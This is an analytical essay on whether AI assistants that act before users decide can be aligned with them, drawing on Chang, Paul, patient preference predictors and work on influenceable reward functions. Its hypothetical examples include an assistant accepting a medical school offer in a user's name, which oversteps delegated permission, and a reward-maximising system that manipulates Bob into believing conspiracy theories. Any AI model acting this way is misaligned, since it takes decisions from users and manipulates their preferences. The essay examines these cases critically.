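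Chang's own example of drifting is becoming a lawyer. Torn between philosophy and law, she took the safer option and found that it didn't fit her. Drifters, she says in the talk, let things like rewards, fear and the ease of an option determine what they do. An assistant that acts first makes one option much easier than the rest, so it could easily lead people to drift instead of choosing. That isn't always bad. According to Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions*, Chang regards drifting for a while as normal and even necessary, but she worries about people who drift through all their major decisions.

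Villiger, who gave the earlier example of a Netflix viewer, thinks AI can help people commit. A conversation with a chatbot might prompt Dana to come up with a reason of her own, or she might recognise a reason in the chatbot's text and adopt it. Villiger accepts that the decision would be the chatbot's if Dana simply asks which course to take and does as it says, but not if she weighs the suggested reason and makes it hers. People often adopt reasons from friends and novels, and we don't usually say that the friend or novelist made their decision. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because the experiments with biased writing assistants found that people can take on a suggested view without noticing.

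Villiger is much less hopeful about systems that infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for someone. If she commits to tennis, she will choose it again next week, as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis, she may play football next week, as if she were indifferent. A system that has only her bookings to go on will treat both hard choices as easy ones. It may tell her that she prefers tennis, when she could still commit to football, or that she is indifferent, when she could commit to either.

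The part about drifting is too pessimistic, because the small-improvement argument suggests a test. Suppose she chooses the cheaper of two otherwise identical tennis sessions 95 per cent of the time when the difference is $2. If tennis and football were equally good to her, the Boltzmann rule implies that with a $2 discount on tennis, she would also choose it over football 95 per cent of the time. If she still chooses tennis only about half the time, she isn't indifferent in the ordinary sense. The test can't separate parity from ignorance or vagueness, and her choices might vary because of the weather. But an assistant that ran it would at least learn that something was unsettled.

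No such test works for a commitment, because someone who has committed to tennis really does prefer it from then on. This hardly matters for next week's booking, since the assistant should book tennis either way. It matters more when the system uses her record to predict the choices of people who haven't committed yet. Dana's application might resemble those of a thousand students who chose medicine. If many of them made medicine the better option for themselves by committing to it, their choices don't show that it is already better for Dana.

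Villiger suggests programming systems to flag possible cases of parity. A system would look for options whose values differ in kind, where neither is ahead on every dimension that matters, and where several explanations fit the data equally well. These criteria would flag Dana's choice, but also many others. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that several explanations fit *any* behaviour equally well, and the choice between the sea and the mountains is also between options that differ in kind. A designer would have to add a measure of how much the decision matters.

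### Can a system predict a commitment?

Someone who builds preference predictors might reply that a commitment is just another thing to predict. Dana's sister may be quite sure that Dana will commit to medicine, and a system with years of Dana's messages may predict it with even more confidence. Suppose the system puts the chance at 95 per cent and is right that she would do so if left alone. It accepts the medical school's offer in her name and turns down the other one.

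If Chang is right, the forecast can't replace the commitment. Committing to medicine would make it better for Dana, but she hasn't committed to it. Promises are similar. A friend may know that you would promise to drive him to the airport if he asked, but if he never asks and you stay in bed, you haven't broken a promise.

Medical ethicists rely on the same distinction. An advance directive is a document in which people state how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) quotes Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's argument that a directive is good evidence of what someone would choose, but that writing it is also a way of deciding. Buchanan and Brock call a competent patient's informed choice "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference".

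This argument doesn't require commitments to be unpredictable. Dana's commitment is still her own even if the sister is confident of it beforehand, provided Dana gets to make it. The problem is acting on the prediction in a way that leaves her nothing to decide.

Acting first need not rule out commitment for ever, because Dana could still commit afterwards. Many people end up in a job or a town without really choosing it and later become devoted to it, and by her second year she might be as devoted to medicine as if she had picked it. But her devotion wouldn't show that the forecast was right, since she might have grown just as devoted to philosophy. She would also have spent a year or more in a life she hadn't yet committed to.

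How much has been lost depends on the decision. A commentary on clinical ethics from the University of Oxford applies Chang's view to disputes over treatment, and argues that choosing actively, rather than leaving it to chance, acknowledges how much the values on each side matter. That is plausible for a child's medical care or a career, but not for breakfast. Anna's sea and mountains may well be on a par, but she has lost little if she drifts into a week by the sea. If hard choices turn out to be hard only because people lack information, the argument from commitment fails altogether, though Dana might still resent learning of her career from a notification.

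### Choices that change the chooser

On the standard account of rational choice, people estimate how good each outcome would be for them, multiply that by its probability, and compare the totals. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that they can't do this when an outcome is an experience of a kind they have never had. Her best-known example is having a first child. Friends can describe parenthood, but on her view you learn what it is like for you, and so how much you value it, only by becoming a parent.

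Parenthood may also change what people value. Someone who loves parties may come to prefer evenings at home. When she decides whether to have a child, she has to choose whether to go by what she wants now or what she would want later, and decision theory doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Paul calls choices that change people in both ways "transformative".

One common reply is that people can use other people's experience. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, for instance, treats the value of the unknown outcome as another uncertainty. Suppose staying childless is worth 50 to Dana on some scale. From surveys of people like her, she estimates a 70 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 70 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth 20. The expected value of parenthood is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55, so she should have the child, even though she can't imagine what being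 a parent will be like.

Villiger doubts that the necessary data exist, although this looks like an ideal job for an AI system. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so hearing that parenthood was worth 70 to someone else is like hearing that it is 70 degrees outside without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. To convert between two people's scales, a system would need two outcomes that it could place on both, and Villiger thinks no such fixed points are available. Researchers can instead ask parents to rate their lives from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", but people may use these words differently, and how much someone likes a life is only part of its value.

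Paul objects that a person who decides this way is guided by the values of an average parent instead of her own. She suggests that people can choose instead by asking whether they want to *find out* what the new life is like and who they would become. Dana may be able to answer that question now, and an assistant could reasonably try to predict her answer. But that would be a prediction of her appetite for discovery, and she could not use it to judge whether she will like the result.

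Villiger argues that training a system on Dana's own messages does not avoid the problem of average values. The system could see how many baby videos she watches and what she wrote in her diary about her nephew. To predict anything from these facts, though, it needs a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos tend to value parenthood more, and that generalisation comes from other people. The system could instead use a rule drawn entirely from Dana's past, for example that she usually enjoys whatever she has written about warmly, but none of her past choices was about having a child.

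This shows that the forecast can't give Dana knowledge of what parenthood would be like for her, but it may still be useful. People use evidence about others for every new experience, and if 95 per cent of parents very like Dana bitterly regretted it, she would be foolish to ignore them. A greater difficulty is that parenthood has already changed the parents who report on it. Most might say they are glad they had children, and most childless people like Dana might be glad they didn't. An assistant could then recommend either life and cite people who are glad they chose it, as the companies that booked the sea and the mountains could cite satisfied customers. Villiger adds that even perfect predictions of how Dana's values would change wouldn't settle whether her present or her future values should count for more.

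### Patients who cannot decide

An assistant that acts for Dana or Anna takes over a decision they could have made, but doctors often have to act for patients who can't decide for themselves. Funer and Hempeler report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key decisions about them are due. Most haven't written an advance directive, so doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement.

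In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman, S, who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue artificial feeding. A prediction can't interrupt her deliberation, because she isn't able to deliberate. It could be wrong, but without it the decision would rest on someone else's guess about what she would want.

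Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a patient preference predictor to improve on that guess. Researchers would ask a representative sample of adults about 110 to 130 questions, covering facts such as age, education and religion, experience of illness, and general goals, such as whether living longer matters more than living well. Respondents would then say whether they would want treatment in a series of imagined situations. Researchers would fit a statistical model to show which characteristics go with which answers. The model would estimate, for example, what a 57-year-old college-educated woman would want if she were unconscious after a head injury and had less than a 1 per cent chance of recovering her ability to reason and communicate.

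Rid and Wendler meant the estimate to inform a discussion between doctors and relatives. It could be one more piece of information, a default the family can reject, or a default that only a compelling reason can override.

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, known as the P4. Developers would further train, or fine-tune, a language model on a patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and perhaps social media. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model about treatments. It would also estimate how sure the patient would be and how she would want others to make the decision, for example whether to involve her family. S's messages might show that she would want to continue feeding even if most women of her age would not.

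### What 70 per cent accuracy means

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) ran the first machine-learning test, using answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large survey of health and ageing. They tried to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer data on the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth. The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted the participants' answers better than their partners did.

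AI would not have to be very accurate to predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. A review cited by Funer and Hempeler found that surrogates misjudged their relatives' wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. Earp and colleagues put surrogates' accuracy only slightly above chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is better, which is when doctors most need to know what the patient would want.

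An even simpler alternative is to assume that everyone wants CPR. In two analyses of the Swiss survey, the share of respondents who did was 58.6 per cent (*Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*) and a weighted 65.2 per cent (*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*). If the mix was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, this assumption would have been right for about 59 to 65 per cent of them, and the best model improved on it by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. That improvement could help a lot of patients, but the model is still far from predicting every patient's preference correctly.

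Language models have so far been about as accurate. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, researchers gave GPT-4 some of the choices made by 50 synthetic patients, which they had generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 then correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the patients' other choices between two treatments, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

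*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers who made the proposal, cites a more impressive figure. Other researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, gave the interviews to language models, and had the models answer a social survey as those people would. The models were about 85 per cent as consistent with people's answers as the people themselves were when they retook the survey two weeks later. The models' accuracy was lower than 85 per cent, because people do not always repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, a model that does 85 per cent as well matches 68 per cent of them.

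Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that those models had access to the interviews while answering. A P4 would have only what it had learned in training, so we can't infer from the result how well one would work.

All of these tests compare predictions with what healthy, or at least competent, people say about imagined situations. Nobody can ask S whether the model was right. Patients who recover might be able to say, but illness can change people, so their answers may differ from those they would have given before. Earp and colleagues accept this and argue that researchers can still compare predictors with surrogates on the same hypothetical questions. This is a fair way to rank methods, but it doesn't show how often any of them matches what a patient would have wanted in the actual situation.

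The Swiss answers also show that the "true" preferences may be unsettled. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside hospital is very unlikely to survive to discharge. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after the researchers allowed for social, regional and health differences. The survey can't prove that learning the odds would change anyone's mind. But if it did, a perfect predictor of the survey answers would recommend CPR to many patients who would refuse it if they knew how rarely it works.

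Rid and Wendler saw part of this problem when they criticised questionnaires that ask whether a person with Alzheimer's disease would want gallbladder surgery without saying how burdensome it would be or how likely it was to help. They wanted every question to specify the burden of treatment, the expected result, its likelihood and how long it would last. Such questions would remove some mistakes, but people who had never considered being in a coma would still have no stored preference about it, and many would presumably still make up their minds on the spot.

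### Does an accurate guess respect the patient?

Some critics think that even an accurate predictor would not be enough. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares using the original predictor to sentencing a criminal by the reoffending rate of people with similar demographics. He thinks a decision about someone's care should depend on that person's own reasons, and S doesn't want or refuse feeding *because* she is 26 and married. He also worries, as covered earlier, that such systems may shape the preferences they predict. This hardly applies to a patient who is already unconscious, but it does apply to people who consult a predictor while they are well.

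The P4 was meant partly to answer the complaint about demographics by drawing on the patient's own words. Earp and colleagues also point out that we don't require relatives to explain a patient's preferences. If a daughter correctly reports that her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors don't ignore her just because she can't say why.

Marchegiani argues that personal data don't solve the proposal's problems. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read the message, with its date and context. Fine-tuning would mix the message with everything else and lose any sign of whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model's answer will rely on patterns from the general population but still sound like her. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements for and against a treatment and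 shows them word for word.

This is good advice when a clear statement exists. It is less convincing for the many patients who will have left dozens of faint clues, none conclusive on its own. A model might combine them better than a tired relative reading through search results. But the family would have to trust a judgement they couldn't easily check, and nobody has yet shown that a model does this well.

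Patients may also care how others reach the decision. Some would hate to have software read their messages, even if it guessed their wishes correctly. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the predictor voluntary. They also cite a survey in which only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. It seems that most people want their family consulted mainly because they expect their family to choose what they would have chosen themselves.

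Funer and Hempeler's objection again rests on the difference between predicting a patient's choice and the patient making one. Doctors should follow what the patient decided in advance if they can, then what the patient would probably have wanted, and only then what seems best for the patient. A predictor, however accurate, belongs at the second step, and its defenders agree. The two sides differ mainly over where to direct effort. Funer and Hempeler want better tools to help people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one, and that the evidence that planning ahead improves care is weak.

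One suggestion combines the two approaches: a P4 could fill in a draft directive while the person is still well, and the person could correct and sign it. The signature would turn a prediction into a decision, at least on paper. But people are likely to accept answers they didn't give when the form is already filled in. They often did so in the altered political surveys, and few people have firmer views on ventilators than on taxes. A blank form with good questions would take longer, but completing it would probably be more of a real decision.

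There is also disagreement about what the system should predict. The ethicist Ben Schwan asked whether it should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's deeper values. Earp and colleagues choose the deeper values. If a man would have refused an injection only because needles terrified him, they don't think doctors should withhold the drug once he is unconscious. That seems humane, but it weakens the evidence for the predictors, because Starke and colleagues scored their models against what people said they wanted, fears and mistakes included. If a system were designed to discount those fears, its predictions would sometimes differ from the survey answers by design, and each difference would count as an error.

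Schwan has also suggested that a predictor might help to justify overruling a patient who *can* decide, if the decision conflicts badly enough with the patient's fundamental commitments. Villiger objects that this assumes the system knows people's values better than they do. It also abandons the best argument for using a predictor, which is that the patient can't be asked. S's doctors may rely on a prediction for that reason. Anna's assistant can send her a message, so it can't justify guessing in the same way unless she has told it not to bother her.

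## Whether an assistant that acts first can be aligned with its user

Anna's assistant could have asked her about June, but it booked the seaside flat first. She had given it permission to make refundable bookings, and she kept the flat when she saw the message. A critic can still argue that the assistant was not aligned with her about that week:

1. An assistant is aligned with its user on a matter only if it acts as the user prefers.
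2. On some matters, the user has no preference before considering the options.
3. On some of those matters, the assistant acts before the user has considered the options.
4. When it does so, there is no preference for its act to match.
5. If the user approves later, the approval is partly a product of the act, so it can't supply the missing match.

If all five steps are right, the assistant isn't aligned with its user on those matters, even if the user is pleased afterwards. The experiments on gambles and prices support the second step for unfamiliar choices between closely matched options, and the experiments on defaults and displayed predictions support the fifth. They don't show how many everyday decisions are like the ones tested, so the argument applies to an unknown share of what assistants do.

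Its conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. The prawn salad went against a preference that Anna already had. If she had no preference about June, the flat can't have gone against one, so the assistant didn't violate her wishes, though it failed to match them.

Leaving the week empty wouldn't have matched a preference either, so the first step, taken literally, counts against waiting as much as against booking. The critic needs a reason to distinguish them, and the obvious one is that waiting leaves Anna free to make up her mind. That is a good reason, but it concerns how the assistant treats her, not whether its act fits what she prefers. Most replies to the argument look for some preference that the booking did match, and the rest abandon matching as the standard.

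### Values that already rank the options

Anna may have no ranking of holidays for June but still have settled views about warmth and quiet. If those views already favour the sea, the second step is wrong about her, because her preference follows from what she cares about.

Whether they do depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose the flat scores 9 out of 10 for warmth and 6 for quiet, while a mountain cabin scores 3 and 8. The flat is 6 points ahead on warmth and 2 behind on quiet, so it wins unless quiet matters to Anna more than three times as much as warmth. She could probably rule that out at once. Now suppose the cabin is in a warmer valley and scores 7 for warmth. The flat is then 2 points ahead on warmth and 2 behind on quiet, so the ranking depends on which she cares about more. She may never have decided, and her answer might depend on how someone asked.

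Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often know how to trade their values against each other in narrow settings, such as planning travel or buying groceries. This is convincing for the train to Leeds, where Anna can easily weigh a cheaper fare against a longer journey, but less so for a free week, because the sea and the mountains would give her different kinds of holiday. Kanwal and Tran add that values shape broad patterns of choice without determining each one, and that shorter-term goals can work against those values. In their example, a person seeks a higher income to support a family, but the extra work interferes with family life. An assistant that found this person more shifts would help them reach the income goal while undermining the commitment to family that motivated it.

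This reply removes from the argument the many cases in which the user's values favour the same option under any weighting the user would accept. Close decisions remain, and preferences seem least settled there. Often that matters little, because if the flat and the cabin come out almost equal, Anna should have a decent week in either. But close decisions can still have high stakes. Medicine and philosophy were close for Dana, and they would give her very different lives.

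### Choosing not to choose

Anna may have thought about whether she wants to be asked, even if she may not have compared the sea with the mountains. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that people often have good reasons to leave a decision to someone else. They may be busy, know little about the subject or not want the responsibility. Sunstein considers it a form of paternalism to make them choose anyway, because it overrides what they want.

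*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) discusses a similar problem with workplace pensions. An employer can enrol everyone and let them opt out, enrol nobody and let them opt in, or require each employee to decide. Critics could call requiring a decision coercive, even though it looks neutral, because employees can't do anything else until they have completed the form. They could make the same complaint about an assistant that made Anna compare a dozen resorts every spring.

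The third step is still true when Anna delegates, since the assistant acts before she has considered the options. But delegation gives the assistant a different preference to match. If she would rather have a holiday arranged for her than arrange one herself, booking either the flat or the cabin matches that preference. By delegating, she has accepted that the choice between them may not reflect any preference of hers. People do the same when they let a friend order for them in a restaurant, and the friend hasn't failed just because the person had no prior preference about the dish.

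If Anna was thinking of train tickets and dentist's appointments when she gave her permission, she may never have considered whether she wanted to be asked about holidays. Her preference about being asked could then be as unsettled as her preference about June.

The wording of the question could also affect what Anna permits. Koralus cites experiments in which people answered differently, on average, when asked which option to reject instead of which to accept. Suppose a setup screen lists ten kinds of job and asks Anna which ones the assistant may do without asking, and she ticks four. If the screen had asked which ones it must check with her first, she would have ticked three others. The remaining three, including holidays, are on neither list. The assistant would have to ask about holidays after the first screen but could go ahead after the second, although Anna has made no decision about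 them in either case.

Her permission for the four jobs she ticked is much firmer, because she would give it under either wording. Koralus also points out that such effects are hard to find and that many choices stay roughly the same however they are presented. A designer could show users both screens at different times and count a job as permitted only if they allow it on both.

Sunstein's more recent paper, "Liberal AI", proposes delegating more than chores to AI. *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay about the paper from the Cosmos Institute, describes what Sunstein calls a "Choice Engine", which would steer people towards what they would choose with adequate information and no behavioural biases, while leaving every option open. Liberal thinkers such as John Stuart Mill defended freedom of choice partly because people know their own circumstances best. The essay says Sunstein thinks this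 defence weakens if an AI system knows more than the person does, though he also warns about manipulation and self-interested designers.

The essay objects that Mill had a second reason, that people develop their judgement by choosing. Someone who defers to a system because it is usually right gets less practice, so the system's advantage grows and deferring makes even more sense. After ten years, Anna might wish not to be asked partly because the assistant has never asked her. The essay cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work, but 17 per cent lower on exams they took without it. This is evidence that people can fail to learn a skill when they hand over the practice, but it doesn't show that they lose track of what they want. Someone who hates planning holidays may also not mind getting worse at it.

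It would be too strict to reject every permission that earlier help has influenced. People also become more willing to leave things to a spouse or an accountant after years of good experience, and we don't usually think this makes their consent worthless. It seems fairer to ask whether Anna treated being consulted as a real alternative, knew that holidays were among the things she was handing over, and could easily take the permission back. If so, delegation is a good answer to the critic about the June week, but it doesn't justify stretching a general permission to cover something the user never had in mind, such as accepting a medical school's offer for Dana.

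### What Anna would choose on reflection

It may already be true in March that Anna would choose the sea if she sat down and thought about June, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The booking would then match an idealised preference, meaning what she would want with better information or more thought, and the fourth step's claim that there was nothing to match would be false.

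This works well when Anna lacks only a fact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe systems that aim to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. If Anna hates noise and builders are about to start work next to the flat, an assistant that knows this can book somewhere else, and she would almost certainly agree with its reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the idea might extend to what people would want if they thought harder.

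Thinking harder has a less predictable result than learning a fact. Anna could think about June by herself, after a call with her sister, or after a hot night when she couldn't sleep. If her evening in April were repeated 100 times with small differences like these, and she chose the sea 97 times, it would be reasonable to say she would choose the sea. If she chose it 55 times, there would be a fact about the odds but no single choice for the booking to match.

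The assistant's 80 per cent could mean that it is fairly sure the user has a strong tendency to choose the sea, or that the user would choose the sea on four evenings out of five.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a more basic problem in the essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, such as giving them more facts, more time or a calmer temperament, and these may lead to different values. The idealised person can't settle which version counts, because we would first have to know which idealised person to ask. Carlsmith concludes that people can decide to treat a hypothetical version of themselves as an authority, but no such version has authority over them automatically. To some extent, people have to decide what to value, and can't just find out what a wiser self would say.

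Carlsmith's argument matters little if every sensible way of reflecting would lead Anna to choose the sea. If different ways would lead her to different choices, someone has to decide which way to use, and if Anna hasn't, whoever designed the assistant will. The Cosmos Institute essay makes a similar complaint about Choice Engines. A system that corrects people's biases needs a rule for telling a bias from a preference. That rule would then partly determine what Anna "really" wants, though she might believe the system had discovered her preference.

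OpenAI addresses this problem in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. It wants its models to consider how users might respond to new information or more time to think, but it rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help the user reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. On this view, a model with good grounds to believe Anna would choose the sea has good reason to suggest it, but she still has to make the choice.

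That may be too cautious for booking a holiday. If Anna would choose the flat after nearly any way of reflecting, and she doesn't want to reflect, an assistant that books it has matched something real about her. This argument is much weaker when her choice would depend on how she reflects. It is also weaker when making the decision has value in itself, as it would for Dana if Chang is right about commitment.

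### Approval after the fact

Under the fifth step, Anna's later approval doesn't count because the booking helped to cause it. But all approval has causes. Anna may love the sea because her parents took her there every summer, and people who are glad of their education judge it with minds that it helped to form. If approval never counted when it was influenced by the thing approved of, hardly anyone's approval of their own upbringing would count.

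The critic needs to show both that the assistant's action caused the user's approval and that the approval is uninformative. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, 70 per cent approved of whichever holiday an assistant had booked, so their approval of the sea couldn't show that it suited them better than the mountains. Anna's approval of the flat would be stronger evidence that it suited her if she would have rejected one that didn't, though people in the choice-blindness experiments often failed to object when given an option they hadn't chosen.

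Later approval can also change the status of an act. In the law of agency, a person can ratify a deal that someone made for them without authority, and if they knew the important facts, it binds them as though they had authorised it. Similarly, Anna could adopt the assistant's booking as her own choice if she keeps the flat knowing what else was available. But ratifying a deal doesn't show that the agent was right to make it. Anna's approval in May could settle where she goes in June without showing that the booking matched anything she preferred in March.

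*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the paper that compares eight standards for AI systems that can influence people, puts the problem of whose approval counts in mathematical form. In the usual model, a system takes actions that change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the results. The paper adds a cognitive state, θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome. An action can now change both the world and the judge:

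(sₜ, θₜ) → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), with probabilities that depend on the action aₜ

Here s is the state of the world and t is the step number. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, Rθ, so the same event can get different scores depending on which version of the person scores it.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each later showing at +100. If the total uses Bob's score at the time of each showing, three showings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises this total will convert him.

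Most people would object to that. But suppose the system gets Bob to exercise, which he dreads at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would welcome the change. So the mathematics can't always show which version of a person should judge. This supports the reply that having a cause doesn't discredit approval, but it also means approval alone can't distinguish good influence from bad.

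One of the eight standards judges everything by the preferences the person ends up with, and it comes closest to relying on later approval. The paper compares it to standard training on human feedback, because annotators judge an answer only after seeing it. This standard ignores the person's earlier preferences, so a system can do well by changing people in any way that leaves them satisfied.

Using the initial state instead also has problems. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only Derek's initial wishes would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable. It isn't clear what this standard would recommend for Anna, because she may not have had a ranking of the sea and the mountains at first.

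### Why doing nothing always passes

The paper also proposes a more cautious standard. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. It counts as unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every θ

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and EUθ(π) is the total reward expected from π when version θ of the person does the scoring. Suppose Anna could come to prefer either the sea or the mountains, and these two versions of her would give the following made-up scores:

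| Policy | Score if she comes to prefer the sea | Score if she comes to prefer the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Book the seaside flat | 60 | −20 |
| Book the mountain cabin | −20 | 60 |

Each booking is worse than doing nothing for one version of Anna, so both fail. Doing nothing passes whatever numbers are in the table, because when π is the policy of doing nothing, the condition becomes EUθ(π₀) ≥ EUθ(π₀), which is always true.

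Inaction can therefore pass even if every version of the person hates it. Suppose everything will be full by May, and both versions of Anna would score a week at home at −50. Doing nothing still passes, although it is now the worst option for both. The two bookings also pass, because −20 is better than −50. For such cases, the paper adds a second condition, which discards a passing policy if another passing policy is better for at least one version of the person and worse for none. This rules out doing nothing but leaves both bookings, with no reason to choose one over the other.

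Given the scores in the table, doing nothing is the only policy left. The paper acknowledges that its standard may often be this restrictive, and suggests that people then consider whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran also expect the standard to recommend inaction in many real situations. An anticipatory assistant could still do a lot under this rule. It could get Anna a $300 refund, for example, because every version of her would presumably like one. The rule would stop it from booking the flat unless waiting would be bad enough.

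Much depends on what "doing nothing" means. When Anna first installs the assistant, it means that she plans her own summer. After the assistant has booked five summers in a row, she may be counting on it, and doing nothing could leave her with no holiday. The mathematics takes this baseline as given, so a designer would have to decide whether to compare the assistant with its own inaction on that occasion or with a life in which Anna never had it.

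### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the first step of the argument. They think preferences are a poor alignment target because preferences change, conflict across settings and are sometimes incomplete. They propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, meaning what people can reasonably expect of a good assistant. In their view, developers already do something similar, because annotators who compare chatbot answers usually judge which one is more helpful, harmless or truthful, and that may not be the answer they would want as users.

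On their account, a good assistant recognises how little it may know about the user's preferences, and is careful about assuming that a preference in one setting holds in another. It respects the values of the user and of other people, and allows the user's values to change without manipulating them. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better.

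If this is the right standard, an assistant can be aligned even when its user has no preference about the matter, and the critic's argument fails.

Whether Anna's assistant met that standard is less clear. Most people would consider a human assistant competent for booking an employer's usual summer flat, refundably and within an agreed budget, but would be appalled if the same assistant accepted a new job on the employer's behalf. If June is a routine matter for Anna, booking the flat was good service, but if it is a hard choice, the assistant should have helped her compare. The assistant can't tell which from her receipts, so it still needs to understand her even if it is held to a role standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each person's preferences to help.

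Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the standards to negotiate and agree on them, but at present companies largely write their own. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency as one of the five values, meaning strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". It also mentions new guidance on how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer.

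Mowshowitz reads the revised Spec as requiring a model to check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want. A free week with a flat available looks like such an opportunity, so without Anna's standing permission, the assistant should probably have messaged her first. Users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles, now including the one about controlling and communicating side effects, so a user could give up some of this protection.

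Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems fairly easy, because most people know they might regret sending one. Anna's week is harder, since she has given no instruction and may not regret anything. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so evidence about what dots actually do would have to come from testing them.

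Koralus proposes a more demanding role, in which AI systems ask questions that help people think instead of steering them towards an answer. Koralus distinguishes agency, the ability to act effectively, from autonomy, which means governing oneself. An assistant that gets Anna good holidays with little effort on her part could increase her agency but reduce her autonomy, because her priorities would come less and less from her. Koralus calls the extreme case "autocomplete for life". Asking Anna what she enjoyed most last summer might help her, but the wording of the question could also influence her answer. If she is tired and busy, she could reasonably prefer to get the flat without the conversation.

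### Limits on changing the user

Kanwal and Tran also give up on matching, but their standard concerns the assistant's influence over time. Since any system that people use a lot will affect what they want, they think alignment should mean keeping that influence within limits. They call this Constructive Alignment. A system would try to improve the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, under five constraints:

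- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between the user's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** when the user looks back at the end of a period, there must not be too much that they wish had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** it must not move the user's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not make the factual beliefs behind the user's preferences less accurate.
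- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what the user wants, the more it should keep the user's options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would run into the critic's fifth step, because the assistant has helped to form the person who looks back. The limit on influence partly makes up for this, since Anna's approval is more convincing if the assistant has hardly changed her. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as:

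Δ(t) = distance between the average θₜ with the assistant and the average θₜ under a baseline

The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. A designer sets one limit on Δ at any moment and another on its total over time. Suppose that without the assistant, there would be a 50 per cent chance each summer that Anna preferred the sea, and that with it the chance is 55, 60, 65 and then 70 per cent. The gaps are 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, which add up to 50. If the total limit were 40, the assistant would exceed it in the fourth summer.

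This formula compares averages, so it can miss some very strong influence. If an assistant tossed a coin to choose between booking a trip to the sea or the mountains, then made its user love whichever it booked, the average chance of preferring the sea would still be 50 per cent. Δ would therefore be zero, even though the assistant had determined every user's taste. To detect this, a designer would have to compare users whose assistants booked the sea with those whose assistants booked the mountains.

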